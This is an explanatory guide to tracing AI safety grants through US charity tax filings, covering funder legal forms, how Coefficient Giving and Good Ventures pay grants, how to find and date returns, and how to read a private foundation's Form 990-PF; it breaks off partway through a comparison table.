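# US Charity Tax Filings as a Source on AI Safety Grants

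## Who funds AI safety work and which funders must report their grants

AI safety work is research, policy work and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it happens inside AI companies, and much of the rest happens at nonprofits and universities, which depend heavily on grants from a fairly small group of donors. Many of these donors publish something about their giving, but they choose what to publish. Separately, US tax law requires most US charities and foundations to file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). These returns are public, and many list grants individually.

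How much a reader can learn about a grant from US charity tax filings depends on the funder's legal form. The law may require one funder to publicly name a research group it supports, while another can give the same group the same amount without telling anyone.

### The kinds of funder

Good Ventures Foundation is the most important private foundation in this field. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set it up to give away their money. It reported $377.4 million in charitable disbursements and $7.94 billion in assets for the year to June 2024, according to *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page in the news organization ProPublica's online collection of nonprofit tax returns.

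Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code covers charities, whose donors can deduct their gifts. The IRS divides charities into private foundations and public charities. A private foundation typically has one major source of money, such as a family or a company, and spends mainly by making grants to others. A public charity usually raises money from many sources, though hospitals, universities and organizations that support another public charity also qualify. The IRS presumes, with some exceptions, that a charity is a private foundation unless the charity notifies it otherwise. According to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, private foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year and may not lobby.

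Public charities can also make grants. One example is Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc., part of the Coefficient Giving group described below. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy Advisors, it held funds that pooled money from several donors, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*.

A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account that a public charity, called the sponsoring organization, owns and runs. According to the IRS, the sponsoring organization has legal control of the money once the donor contributes it, and the donor can only advise on grants and investments. Coefficient Giving uses DAFs at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust.

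Funders who want to pay for lobbying often use a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt "social welfare" organization that may lobby without limit but whose donors get no tax deduction. Coefficient Giving has one, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, which spent $58.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* (the fund's old name).

Wealthy donors have used limited liability companies (LLCs), an ordinary business form, for philanthropy since at least 2004. An LLC can make grants, buy shares and lobby, and its owners can take the assets back. Marcus Owens, who once ran the IRS division for exempt organizations, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that giving this way offers "absolute control and complete privacy". The main drawback is that the owners generally get no tax deduction until the company gives to a charity.

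Companies also give. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). The company has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November 2026, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a wholly owned LLC "rather than a 501(c)(3)" so that it can switch between forms of giving. Anthropic has not yet announced when the fund will start paying out.

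The remaining funders are individuals, who file no public returns. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the best-known example in AI safety, and his money pays for most of the grants made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly rounds. If he gives directly to a research group, outsiders will usually learn of it only if he or the group announces it.

The table sets out what each type of funder files and what the public can see.

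| Type of funder | Example | Return | Are recipients public? | Are donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Good Ventures Foundation | Form 990-PF | Yes, grant by grant | Yes |
| Public charity | Coefficient Giving Advisors | Form 990 | US organizations, yes; recipients abroad, no | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Coefficient Giving's accounts at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | None of its own; the sponsoring organization files Form 990 | As for a public charity, but with no link to the account | No |
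| 501(c)(4) body | Coefficient Giving Action Fund | Form 990 | As for a public charity | No |
| LLC or other company | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | No charity return | No | No |
| Individual | Jaan Tallinn | No public return | No | Not applicable |

Charities list their large donors on Schedule B. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a private foundation's list is public. A public charity reports its donors' names to the IRS, but the names are withheld from the public. The amounts are generally public. A 501(c)(4) organization does not have to give the IRS the names unless the agency asks for them.

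Most organizations that do AI safety work are public charities or universities, and a public charity's own tax return does not show who funded it. Anyone tracing the money therefore has to search the returns of possible funders for the recipient's name.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake in 2025 into a nonprofit they have not identified. If that nonprofit is a private foundation, its public tax return should name them as contributors, but if it is a public charity or a 501(c)(4) organization, the public copy can omit their names.

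### How a Coefficient Giving grant gets paid

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. Tuna and Moskovitz have supplied most of its money throughout, though it now also seeks other large donors.

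Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is best understood as an adviser. Good Ventures has the money but, at least as of 2025, had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most of those staff work in two entities that make no grants. Researchers typically work at Coefficient Giving Research, a nonprofit, and the people who investigate and recommend grants work at Coefficient Giving LLC.

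When Open Philanthropy split from GiveWell, *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky 2017) explained why the organization chose to be an LLC. A private foundation would have had less freedom to spend staff time on investments or on gifts to organizations outside section 501(c)(3), and Karnofsky and his colleagues valued that freedom more than the tax deduction. He also wrote that the LLC would stop filing nonprofit tax forms, while the nonprofits that made the grants would keep filing theirs.

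Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how a typical grant is made. An investigator finds a promising organization, talks to it and studies the case for funding, usually over one to three months. The investigator then writes up the case, and senior staff decide whether to give conditional approval. If they do, a separate grants team collects the paperwork and sends a formal recommendation to the body that will pay, which may be Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving Advisors or a sponsoring organization such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The paying body does its own legal checks and makes the formal decision. In 2024, the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits outside the university sector and 76 days for foreign universities.

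Legally, the paying body decides whether to fund a grant, but in practice Coefficient Giving does. More than 99.5% of the grants its staff have conditionally approved have been funded, and most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request.

How a grant appears in tax returns depends on which entity pays it. Suppose Coefficient Giving recommends $2 million for a US nonprofit that studies how to detect deception in AI models. If Good Ventures pays, its return lists the grant under the nonprofit's name. If the money comes from the account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, that foundation's return lists the grant among those it makes for all its other donors, with nothing connecting it to Coefficient Giving. Grantees also find this confusing enough that Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* include one about why a grant comes from "a differently-named entity".

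Many public charities keep their status by showing the IRS that they have broad public support. In the same document, Coefficient Giving tells grantees that money from its donor-advised funds counts toward that test, while money from Good Ventures or the Action Fund does not. A young organization that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving therefore has a good reason to prefer a donor-advised fund, even if it has no wish for privacy, and this may push more money through that route, which is harder to trace.

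A search by name finds very little of this. Returns for 2024 and earlier use the old name, Open Philanthropy, and ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy* page covers an organization that spent only $7.3 million in 2024, including $4.8 million on salaries. This appears to be the research nonprofit, now called Coefficient Giving Research. The search also finds the Action Fund, but not Good Ventures, which has an unrelated name.

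Good Ventures' filings show only part of the money that Coefficient Giving has directed. Good Ventures' charitable disbursements were $1.63 billion over the eleven fiscal years to June 2024, while Coefficient Giving (2025) reported in November 2025 that it had directed more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014. The Good Ventures figure ends 17 months earlier, but adding those months at its latest rate, or about $530 million, would still leave close to half of the money to other payers. This estimate is rough because some of what Good Ventures disbursed may have gone to other vehicles in the group or toward costs other than grants.

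### What the law requires and what funders volunteer

A private foundation must disclose all its grantees and the amounts on its tax return. Inside Philanthropy's *What Is a Private Foundation?* notes that most have no website, so the return is often the only way to learn what they do. The return also includes a total for the year, and an officer signs it under penalties of perjury, so a foundation cannot simply leave out a grant it would rather not publicize.

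Grant databases, which funders publish voluntarily on their own sites, are more useful than tax returns for learning what a funder was trying to achieve. Coefficient Giving, for example, sorts its grants by cause and by default posts each grant's purpose and its reasons for making it. A tax return has no room to explain why a project deserved money, and its brief description of a grant's purpose is often too general to identify the project.

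A funder that publishes a total voluntarily has no duty to document it. Coefficient Giving published a figure of "more than $4 billion", and a year later Pollard gave the total since 2014 as more than $8 billion. The organization has been growing fast, so part of the difference may be new giving, and part may come from counting something else, such as commitments not yet paid. Outsiders cannot tell how much each explains, because neither figure comes with a list of grants that adds up to it. With a foundation's tax return, readers can at least add up the grants listed and compare the sum with the signed total.

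### Deciding what counts as an AI safety grant

No tax form has a category for AI safety. Nonprofit databases attach a subject code to each organization, but these codes are almost no use for finding AI safety funders. ProPublica reasonably lists Good Ventures under philanthropy and grantmaking, but it lists the Open Philanthropy research body under "Adult, Continuing Education" and the Action Fund under community improvement. The Action Fund's mission statement from its return for 2022, reproduced in Intellispect's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, is about more effective giving for public policy and social welfare. Searching these entries for "artificial intelligence" would find neither the research body nor the Action Fund.

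Readers have to decide whether each grant counts as AI safety funding, and reasonable people will decide differently. A grant to a nonprofit that works only on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, is easy to classify. General support for an organization that works on both AI and pandemics is harder to classify because the return lists only the total. For a grant to a university, the return may name the university but not the laboratory.

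Anthropic's recent giving shows how much a total for AI safety funding can depend on the definition used. Besides the $40 million for Public First Action, the company has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labor market and $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI. A definition limited to technical research would include none of this money. Including advocacy for safeguards would bring the total to $40 million, and also including work on AI's effects on jobs would bring it to $240 million. Most people would probably leave out the fellowship, since its purpose is to spread the use of AI.

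A funder's own categories only partly identify its AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving keeps most of its AI grants in a fund named Navigating Transformative AI, but some are in a broader fund for global catastrophic risks, and other funders categorize their grants differently. Anyone who totals grants from several funders needs their own rule for which grants to include, written before they start counting and applied to every return in the same way.

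## Getting the filings and dating the grants in them

Most of these returns are free to read online, and finding one usually takes a few minutes. Working out when the funder paid a particular grant takes more care, because a return comes out long after the payment and different websites label the same return with different years.

### Finding a return

The search starts with the funder's employer identification number (EIN), the tax number that identifies an organization across filings. It is on the first page of every return. Good Ventures' EIN is 46-1008520. An organization normally keeps its EIN when it changes its name, so searching by EIN finds returns from the Open Philanthropy years that a search for "Coefficient Giving" would miss. Public charities must also give the EINs of the US organizations they fund, but private foundations need only give names and addresses. The Aspen Institute's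 *Comments on U.S. Tax-Exempt Income Tax Return, Form 990 Series* (2025), a letter to the IRS from a group of nonprofits and researchers who use the data, asked the agency to require grantees' EINs from private foundations too.

ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer is the easiest place to look next. It covers returns that the IRS has processed since 2012 and links to the full documents where it can. It leaves out organizations that file only Form 990-N, a short electronic notice available to those making less than $50,000 a year. According to Uchida's *Who funds your nonprofit?* (2026), these very small nonprofits make up nearly 60% of the US total, so a new AI safety group may have no page because it is small.

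The IRS's own Tax Exempt Organization Search also works by name or EIN, according to the *Tax Exempt Organization Search (TEOS) Dataset Guide*. The search is worth checking when ProPublica seems to be missing a year, since ProPublica gets its copies from the IRS.

Finding every funder of one research group requires searching many returns at once, and the IRS publishes bulk files for this in XML, a machine-readable format. There is usually one file for each month, though November 2025 has four. The files are awkward to use because, according to the Aspen Institute letter, users had to download the whole series, more than a terabyte, to learn which returns were new.

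The XML files can also be missing some or all of a funder's grants. Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on charities, found more than 2,000 such filings for fiscal years 2019 to 2024 among funders that gave at least $500,000 in a year. In some of these, the only "recipient" is a note such as "See attachment". A funder that seems to have made no grants may therefore have made many. The next step is to check the PDF, but Candid found that in many cases it had no grant list either.

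Organizations sometimes amend their returns, so it helps to check for an amended version before using one. ProPublica warns that its pages may not reflect amended returns, and that two download links for the same year may mean the organization filed a correction. The first page of the form has a box marked "Amended return". According to Giving Compass' *Why can't I find recent-year data for a specific nonprofit?*, late filings and amendments can arrive for 12 to 18 months after an organization's year ends, so totals from recent returns are worth rechecking later.

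### Asking the organization for a copy

If the latest return is not online, the organization may still have to provide it. A Treasury regulation, *Public inspection and distribution of applications for tax exemption and annual information returns*, requires tax-exempt organizations to let anyone inspect their returns at their offices during business hours. They must also supply copies, normally the same day if someone asks in person and within 30 days if the request comes in writing, which includes email.

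The organization generally has to make each return available for three years and can charge no more per page than the IRS does, according to the accounting firm Hawkins Ash. However, under a companion regulation, *Making applications and returns widely available*, an organization that has properly posted the return online can decline to send copies, though it must still allow inspection.

The penalties for refusing a request are modest. The people responsible may owe $20 for each day of delay, up to $10,000 per return, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. A willful refusal adds $5,000 per return under section 6685 of the tax code. Anyone whose request is refused can report it to the IRS in writing, according to the law firm Venable's *Public Disclosure Rules for Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2000).

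A request is most useful in the weeks after an organization files, before the return reaches the public sites. Private foundations must also send their returns to the attorney general of each state where they are registered, so those offices are another place to try. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023, for example, lists California.

### How old a grant is when it becomes public

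A return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the fiscal year ends, about four and a half months later. An organization can get six more months by filing Form 8868 by that date. Tax990, a company that sells filing software, says the extension is automatic and the IRS asks for no explanation. A deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day.

A funder that uses the full extension files its return about 10.5 months after its tax year ends. By then, a grant paid on the last day of the year is 10.5 months old and one paid on the first day is 22.5 months old. The average is 16.5 months if the funder spread its grants evenly over the year. Without the extension, the range is 4.5 to 16.5 months. IRS delays add to these figures, and tracing money through an intermediary also means waiting for a second organization's return.

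Many funders use the calendar year, so their returns for 2025 were due on May 15, 2026, or on November 16 with the extension. Some file early. By late August 2026, ProPublica's *Venables Foundation* and *Louis & Kathleen Ventura Family Foundation* both showed returns for the year to December 2025. For funders like these, grants up to December 2025 are already visible. As of early December 2026, a funder that waited until November has probably filed, but its return has probably not reached the public sites. If so, the newest grants a reader can see from that funder are from December 2024, about 23 months ago.

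Good Ventures' fiscal year ends on June 30, so its return is due in mid-November, or in mid-May with an extension. Its return for the year to June 2023 shows that it used the extension and paid $15.5 million in tax with the request (Form 8868). In January 2026, the newest return on its ProPublica page was still the one for the year to June 2024. Another foundation with a June year-end had its 2025 return on ProPublica by February 20, 2026.

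Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2025 was due by May 15, 2026 at the latest. It appears to be the source of the newest Good Ventures grants on Kindora, a site that repackages tax data for fundraisers. These include two grants, totaling about $4.6 million, to MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, and $2.5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The newest Good Ventures grants visible in December 2026 are therefore probably from June 2025. With an extension, its next return is not due until May 17, 2027, when a grant from July 2025 will be 22.5 months old.

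The same calculation gives a rough date for learning more about the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved into an unnamed nonprofit in 2025. If that nonprofit uses the calendar year and took the extension, its return was due on November 16, 2026 and may appear online in early 2027. If its fiscal year ends in June and it received the shares in the second half of 2025, the return may not be due until May 2027.

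### One return, several years

The year printed on each IRS form is the year in which the fiscal year begins. Good Ventures' return for July 2022 to June 2023 is on the 2022 form, so an accountant would call it the return for tax year 2022. ProPublica lists the same return under 2023 because it uses the year in which the period ends.

Other data sites label this return with different years. Lucido uses "filing year 2022", while GrantExec uses 2024, probably because Good Ventures filed it in 2024. Readers can identify the return on either site by its assets, which were $5.86 billion on June 30, 2023.

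On a third site, Grantable, "2024" seems to mean the next return. Grantable reports $357.5 million of giving for that year, up 11.4% from the year before. An 11.4% increase on the $320.9 million in grants paid shown in the return for the year to June 2023 gives the same total. The "2024" figures for Good Ventures' giving, $312.5 million on GrantExec and $357.5 million on Grantable, thus cover different 12-month periods.

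Kindora labels its newest Good Ventures return "fiscal year 2026", which would normally mean the year ending June 2026, but the grants seem to be from an earlier period. The two to MATS are for its winter 2024–25 training cohort, and it would be odd to pay for that cohort after the summer of 2025. Another grant funds loans to organizations still waiting for money from USAID, the US foreign aid agency, which suggests it was made in the months after the government froze foreign aid in January 2025. Kindora most likely uses the year of filing, as GrantExec does. Anyone who read the label as the fiscal year would date the MATS grants about a year too late.

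The table shows how the labels line up. The last row rests on this reading of Kindora's data.

| Period covered | Year on the form | Year the period ends, as ProPublica labels it | Labels on other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 to June 2023 | 2022 | 2023 | Lucido: 2022; GrantExec: 2024 |
| July 2023 to June 2024 | 2023 | 2024 | Grantable: 2024 |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 2024 | 2025 | Kindora: 2026 |

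The safest method is to ignore the labels and record the start and end dates at the top of the return's first page. This also avoids counting a return twice, or skipping one, when combining data from two sites.

Opening the return also guards against other errors. GrantExec counts 262 grants in the year to June 2023, while Grantable's growth figures imply about 464 for what should be the same year. GrantExec also lists Georgetown University in Cambridge, Massachusetts, although it is in Washington, DC.

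Even the original return rarely gives an exact date. Its main grant list has no column for payment dates, so a grant in Good Ventures' return for the year ending June 2025 could have been paid in either 2024 or 2025. The grant's description sometimes narrows this down, as it does for the USAID loans. For certain grants to organizations that are not public charities, private foundations must also attach a statement that includes the grant's date. For most other grants, a reader who needs the month has to look for an announcement or an entry in the funder's grant database.

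### Delays at the IRS

The lags above assume that the IRS publishes returns soon after it receives them, but between 2020 and 2023 it often did not. Koob (2021), in *Where are the 2019 (and 2020) 990s?*, reported that by April 2021 Candid had received 348,330 filings for 2019, about half of what it expected and 37% fewer than it had for 2018 a year earlier. Private foundations were worse affected. At a later count, Candid still had only about 76% of their returns for 2019, measured against earlier years. According to ProPublica, the IRS at one point had a backlog of nearly half a million unreleased returns. A large release in May 2023 cleared much of the backlog and raised Candid's total for 2021 and 2022 combined from about 60,000 filings to more than 800,000.

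The problems in 2025 were smaller. The download page was down for about a month early in the year, according to the Aspen Institute letter, and the bulk PDF files were unavailable from February until at least September. By September, the IRS was again releasing XML files regularly.

The federal government shut down that fall. According to the accounting firm EisnerAmper, the IRS planned to keep only 39,870 of its roughly 74,000 employees at work from October 8, and the division that handles tax-exempt organizations was among those with the largest cuts. The IRS (2025) said that filing deadlines had not changed. Extended returns for calendar year 2024 were due on November 17, so the timing was bad for anyone waiting for them. Thomson Reuters reported that the American Institute of CPAs had warned that the shutdown would slow the processing of those returns.

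It is hard to say how much the release of charity returns slowed in 2025 and 2026, because no one seems to have published an average release time for those years. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Watchdog Warns of Delayed Refunds After Shutdown, Staff Drop* (2026) reported that the IRS's backlog of tax returns had grown by 129%, but that figure covers tax returns in general and is of little use for estimating delays to charity returns.

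The accountants for the New Venture Fund, a large public charity, dated its return November 6, 2025, and it was on ProPublica's *New Venture Fund* (2025) by February 8, 2026, so the delay was at most 94 days, even with the shutdown. The IRS says it updates its bulk files monthly, but on February 2, 2026 its page still listed the latest XML release as December 17. On July 7, the newest file was for May. Allowing one to three months for an electronically filed return to appear online seems reasonable, though these few examples cannot rule out much longer waits for some organizations.

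Uchida, who works at Candid, gives a much longer figure, writing that the IRS takes "up to two years" to publish returns. Koob's explanation is more useful because it includes the different fiscal years, the six-month extensions and the IRS's processing time. Uchida also notes that Candid had just under 100,000 filings for 2025 by January 2026, compared with nearly 700,000 for a full year. The gap is mostly due to deadlines, since returns for calendar year 2025 were not due until May.

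The IRS also has to remove some information from returns before posting them. According to EY (2026), the IRS plans to automate that work and modernize its search tool in fiscal year 2026, which could shorten the wait. Until then, if a funder's filing deadline has passed and its return is still not online, the quickest way to get it is usually to email the funder.

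## Reading a private foundation's return

Form 990-PF is 13 pages long before attachments, and most of it deals with a foundation's finances and taxes. The grant list comes near the end, in Part XIV. Readers can use the other parts to check that list and find money not on it. Good Ventures Foundation's return for July 2022 to June 2023 is a useful example because it has almost every kind of entry.

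| Part | What it covers | What Good Ventures reported |
|---|---|---|
| Top of page 1 | Name, EIN, period and total assets | $5.86 billion in assets |
| I | Income and spending | $2.21 billion in income, $423.4 million in expenses |
| II and III | Assets, debts and the change in net assets | $188.2 million in unpaid grants among its debts |
| IV and V | Capital gains and the tax on investment income | $25.8 million in tax |
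| VI | Yes-or-no questions about following the law | Grants to individuals and to organizations that are not charities |
| VII | Officers, employees and contractors | No employees and no paid officers |
| VIII | Charitable work the foundation runs itself, and charitable investments | None |
| IX to XII | The minimum payout | $196.8 million required, $337.7 million distributed |
| XIII | Foundations that mainly run their own programs | Not applicable |
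| XIV | Grants paid and promised | $320.9 million paid, $134.7 million promised |
| XV | Sources of income | $2.2 million in earlier grants that came back |
| XVI | Links to tax-exempt organizations that are not charities | Common control with the Open Philanthropy Action Fund |
| Schedule B | Donors | Two |

Parts IX to XII show how the 5% payout rule works. The 5% applies to the average value of a foundation's investments during the year, which for Good Ventures was $4.41 billion after a small allowance for cash. Subtracting taxes and adding back the returned grants gave a minimum payout of $196.8 million. Good Ventures distributed $140.9 million more than that and can count the surplus toward later years, so the payout rule is a poor guide to how much it will give.

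### The grant list

For each grant, Part XIV lists the recipient's name, address and a code for its legal status, along with the grant's purpose and amount. For individual recipients, Part XIV also lists any relationship to the foundation's managers or main donors. The table shows some of the AI entries, with a few purposes shortened.

| Recipient | Status | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University | PC | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $17,890,000 |
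| Horizon Institute for Public Service | PC | General support | $11,837,990 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | PC | Research on AI and computing trends | $6,020,919 |
| Redwood Research Group | PC | Co-working space for people working on humanity's long-run future | $3,000,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | GOV | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $2,123,236 |
| Alignment Research Center | PC | Research related to AI alignment | $1,250,000 |
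| AI Safety Support Ltd, Australia | PC | Alignment theory research | $979,080 |
| Modulo Research Ltd, UK | NC | Sharing findings and advancing safe AI | $257,049 |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank that studies AI and other technologies with security uses. Horizon places technology experts in government and policy jobs, and Redwood is an AI safety research group. None of these three entries contains "AI", so searching the purposes for that keyword would miss $32.7 million.

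Some of that money may not belong in an AI safety total. CSET also works on biotechnology, though the return lists one of its biotechnology projects separately, at $1.18 million. The Redwood grant paid for an office, and its purpose suggests that some people there may have worked on risks other than AI. A reader who classifies grants by recipient would count the whole $3 million, but one who classifies them by purpose might leave it out.

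Recipients with similar names are also easy to confuse. The return lists $3 million in general support for the "ARC Research Institute", which appears to be the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organization, rather than the Alignment Research Center, also known as ARC. The Arc Institute's address is in Palo Alto, California, and the Alignment Research Center's is in Covina, California, so copying the address along with the name helps tell them apart.

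The status codes have these meanings:

- **PC:** a public charity, or a foreign organization that the foundation treats as equivalent to one.
- **GOV:** a government body, including many state universities.
- **PF:** another private foundation.
- **NC:** an organization that fits none of the categories above, such as a company or some foreign nonprofits.
- **I:** an individual.

The codes are a poor way to filter for research grants. Stanford is listed under PC and Berkeley under GOV, while the University of Washington appears under both because some of its grants go through a separate university foundation. A reader who kept only the PC entries would miss grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

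The codes are more useful for finding extra detail. When a recipient is coded NC or PF, the foundation usually has to monitor how the recipient spends the money and attach a statement to the return. Good Ventures' statement covers 35 grants and gives the date and amount of each one, how much the recipient had spent, and when the recipient sent in reports. For example, Good Ventures made a $5.5 million grant to Metaculus, a forecasting company, in May 2022. It paid half on May 27 and half on January 5, 2023, and Metaculus had reported spending $1.6 million. The Modulo grant dates from November 22, 2022, and Good Ventures had not yet received a report on it.

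Some lines in the main list are identical. For example, two each show $204,119 to the Federation of American Scientists for a fellowship on AI and biosecurity. Identical lines could be separate payments, so it is safer to keep both unless the full list adds up to more than the total on the return.

### Recipients abroad and individuals

Unlike a public charity, a private foundation has to name its foreign recipients. Good Ventures' list includes $762,300 to the University of Toronto for projects related to AI alignment and $260,499 to the Technion, a university in Israel, for interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally. A public charity's return would have shown each grant's region, purpose and amount, but not the university's name.

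The country codes on the return are easy to misread. The return uses GM for Germany, SN for Singapore, AS for Australia and AU for Austria. In the more common international system, GM is Gambia and SN is Senegal. Kindora's summary of Good Ventures lists Gambia and Senegal among its recipients' countries, probably because of this confusion. The city in the address usually shows which country is meant.

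The return also names every person who received a scholarship, fellowship or prize, but gives the foundation's address instead of their own. These awards make up 202 of the 464 lines in the list but only about $8.5 million, less than 3% of the money. They are also the reason two data sites differ on the number of grants in this return. GrantExec's count of 262 matches the grants to organizations alone, while the 464 implied by Grantable's figures matches the whole list.

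Twenty-five of the individual awards, ranging from $10,000 to $140,227 and totaling $1.7 million, are for an AI Fellows Program. Another 11, worth $0.9 million, are for a technology policy fellowship that may have covered AI among other subjects. Dozens more are described only as "educational scholarship" or "research scholarship", so the amount for people studying AI safety is probably higher than $1.7 million. The return does not show which universities the recipients attended.

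### Paid this year or promised for later

Part XIV lists grants "paid during the year" separately from those "approved for future payment". A multiyear grant can appear in both lists. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $1,533,869 for work on AI policy and had another $3,282,841 approved for future payment, so the full commitment was about $4.8 million. Northeastern University received $355,870 for a project on controlling AI and had another $244,130 approved. Those two amounts total exactly $600,000, which suggests they are parts of one grant.

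Adding the two lists together shows what the foundation had committed, but the unpaid grants should appear again in a later return when the foundation pays them. Anyone totaling several years should therefore use only the paid lists. Otherwise, the $3.3 million for the Center for a New American Security could be counted twice.

Promises can also change. The largest entry in the second list is $36 million for an innovation program at USAID. Only later returns can show how much of it Good Ventures paid before the 2025 freeze on foreign aid.

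Part I has two totals for grants because of the same difference between promising and paying. Good Ventures keeps its books using accrual accounting, which records a grant as an expense when the foundation commits to it. The column for charitable spending has to use cash accounting, which records a grant when the money is paid. In the first year, a grant like Northeastern's would appear as $600,000 in the books and $355,870 in the cash column.

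Good Ventures reported $369.4 million in grants on its books and $320.9 million in cash, a gap of $48.4 million. Most of the gap is a $46.9 million increase in grants payable (grants promised but not yet paid), which Part II lists as $141.3 million at the start of the year and $188.2 million at the end. The return has no explanation for the remaining $1.6 million.

Grants payable are $53.5 million higher than the second grant list, probably because the list covers only promises made during the year, while the balance sheet also includes unpaid parts of older grants. If so, about $86 million of the $320.9 million in cash went toward grants that Good Ventures had approved in earlier years. The January 2023 payment to Metaculus is one example. A rise in payments can therefore reflect a decision made a year or more earlier.

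The return has four different totals that someone could mistake for the year's grants:

| Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $423.4 million | All expenses on the books, including taxes and investment costs |
| $369.4 million | Grants on the books |
| $337.7 million | Cash spent on charitable purposes, including the cost of making grants |
| $320.9 million | Grants paid in cash |

ProPublica's summary shows the first and third of these, as "expenses" and "charitable disbursements", so a reader who wants the grant total has to open the return. The last figure best measures how much money reached recipients. The second better measures how much the foundation decided to give, but it can vary more from year to year.

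A foundation can also pay out more in grants during a year than it records as new grants. In the year to June 2024, Good Ventures' total expenses and its charitable disbursements were almost equal, at about $377 million each. Since the expenses also include taxes and investment costs, the grants on its books were probably smaller than the grants it paid. Its total liabilities also fell from $215.6 million to $175.4 million, so it seems to have paid more toward old grant commitments than it promised in new ones.

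### Spending outside the grant list

A foundation can pay an organization for services as well as give it a grant, and payments for services appear in Part VII. Good Ventures paid Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, $690,000 for "project consulting". The grant list also shows $1.96 million to Rethink Priorities for the work of Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. A search of the grant list alone would find only about three-quarters of what Good Ventures paid Rethink Priorities that year. The return does not show whether the consulting was related to AI.

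The largest contract was $14.4 million for "grant administration", about 4.5% of the grants paid. It went to Philanthropic Services Corp, which has the same address as the foundation. Some of this money may have paid for the work of Open Philanthropy's staff, but the return does not show whether it did.

A foundation has to list only the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $50,000. The lowest-paid of the five that Good Ventures listed was a law firm, which received $427,965. Good Ventures also paid more than $50,000 each to five other contractors that it did not name in the return, and one of them could be an AI research group.

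The names of contractors, like those of grantees, need careful reading. Good Ventures paid $1.6 million for investment management to Value Aligned Research Advisors, a firm whose name sounds like that of an AI alignment group.

Other parts of the return help rule out some routes for the money. Good Ventures reported no transfers to the Action Fund or any similar organization, although the two are under common control. It also answered "no" to the question of whether it had given to a donor-advised fund that it or its insiders advised. Its grant list includes neither the Silicon Valley Community Foundation nor the National Philanthropic Trust, which hold Coefficient Giving's accounts. Any money that went into those accounts that year probably came from someone else, such as Moskovitz and Tuna directly.

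### Donors and investments

Schedule B lists two donors. Moskovitz gave $1.91 billion, nearly all of it in publicly traded shares that arrived on June 15, 2023, two weeks before the fiscal year ended. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, gave $161,864. It is surprising for an AI safety organization to give money to a large funder, and the return includes no explanation.

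The donor list shows whose money pays for the grants, but it is little help in predicting them. According to ProPublica, contributions to Good Ventures were $170.5 million in the year to June 2022, $1.91 billion the next year and $801.2 million the year after. Its charitable disbursements stayed between $338 million and $377 million in each of those years.

The investment schedules list the foundation's shares company by company, which helps readers check for conflicts of interest. Good Ventures, for example, pays for work on AI policy and owns shares in companies that such policy could affect. On June 30, 2023, it held $280.6 million in Microsoft, $278.3 million in the chip designer Nvidia and $226.4 million in the chip manufacturer TSMC. It also held $192.8 million in Google's parent, Alphabet, and $135.3 million in ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. These five holdings made up 46%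 of the $2.41 billion in its stock schedule.

Stakes in private companies can appear there too. The schedule includes $88.9 million in Impossible Foods and $27.0 million in the fusion company Helion Energy but nothing in Anthropic, so Good Ventures does not seem to have held Anthropic shares directly at the time. It could have had an indirect stake, because the return gives only totals for its private equity ($847.1 million) and venture capital ($173.3 million), without naming the funds or the companies they own.

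### The return for the year to June 2025

The full return for the year to June 2025 does not yet seem to be on the main free sites. The best substitute is Kindora, which shows 50 Good Ventures grants that probably come from that return, along with total assets of $10.1 billion. The table compares the AI entries from the earlier return with what Kindora shows.

| Recipient or program | July 2022 to June 2023 | Kindora, probably July 2024 to June 2025 |
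|---|---|---|
| CSET at Georgetown | $17.89 million | Not shown |
| Horizon Institute | $11.84 million | Not shown |
| MIT, research on AI and computing trends | $6.02 million | $3.81 million in two payments |
| Redwood Research | $3.00 million | Not shown |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $2.12 million | $2.47 million |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Not shown |

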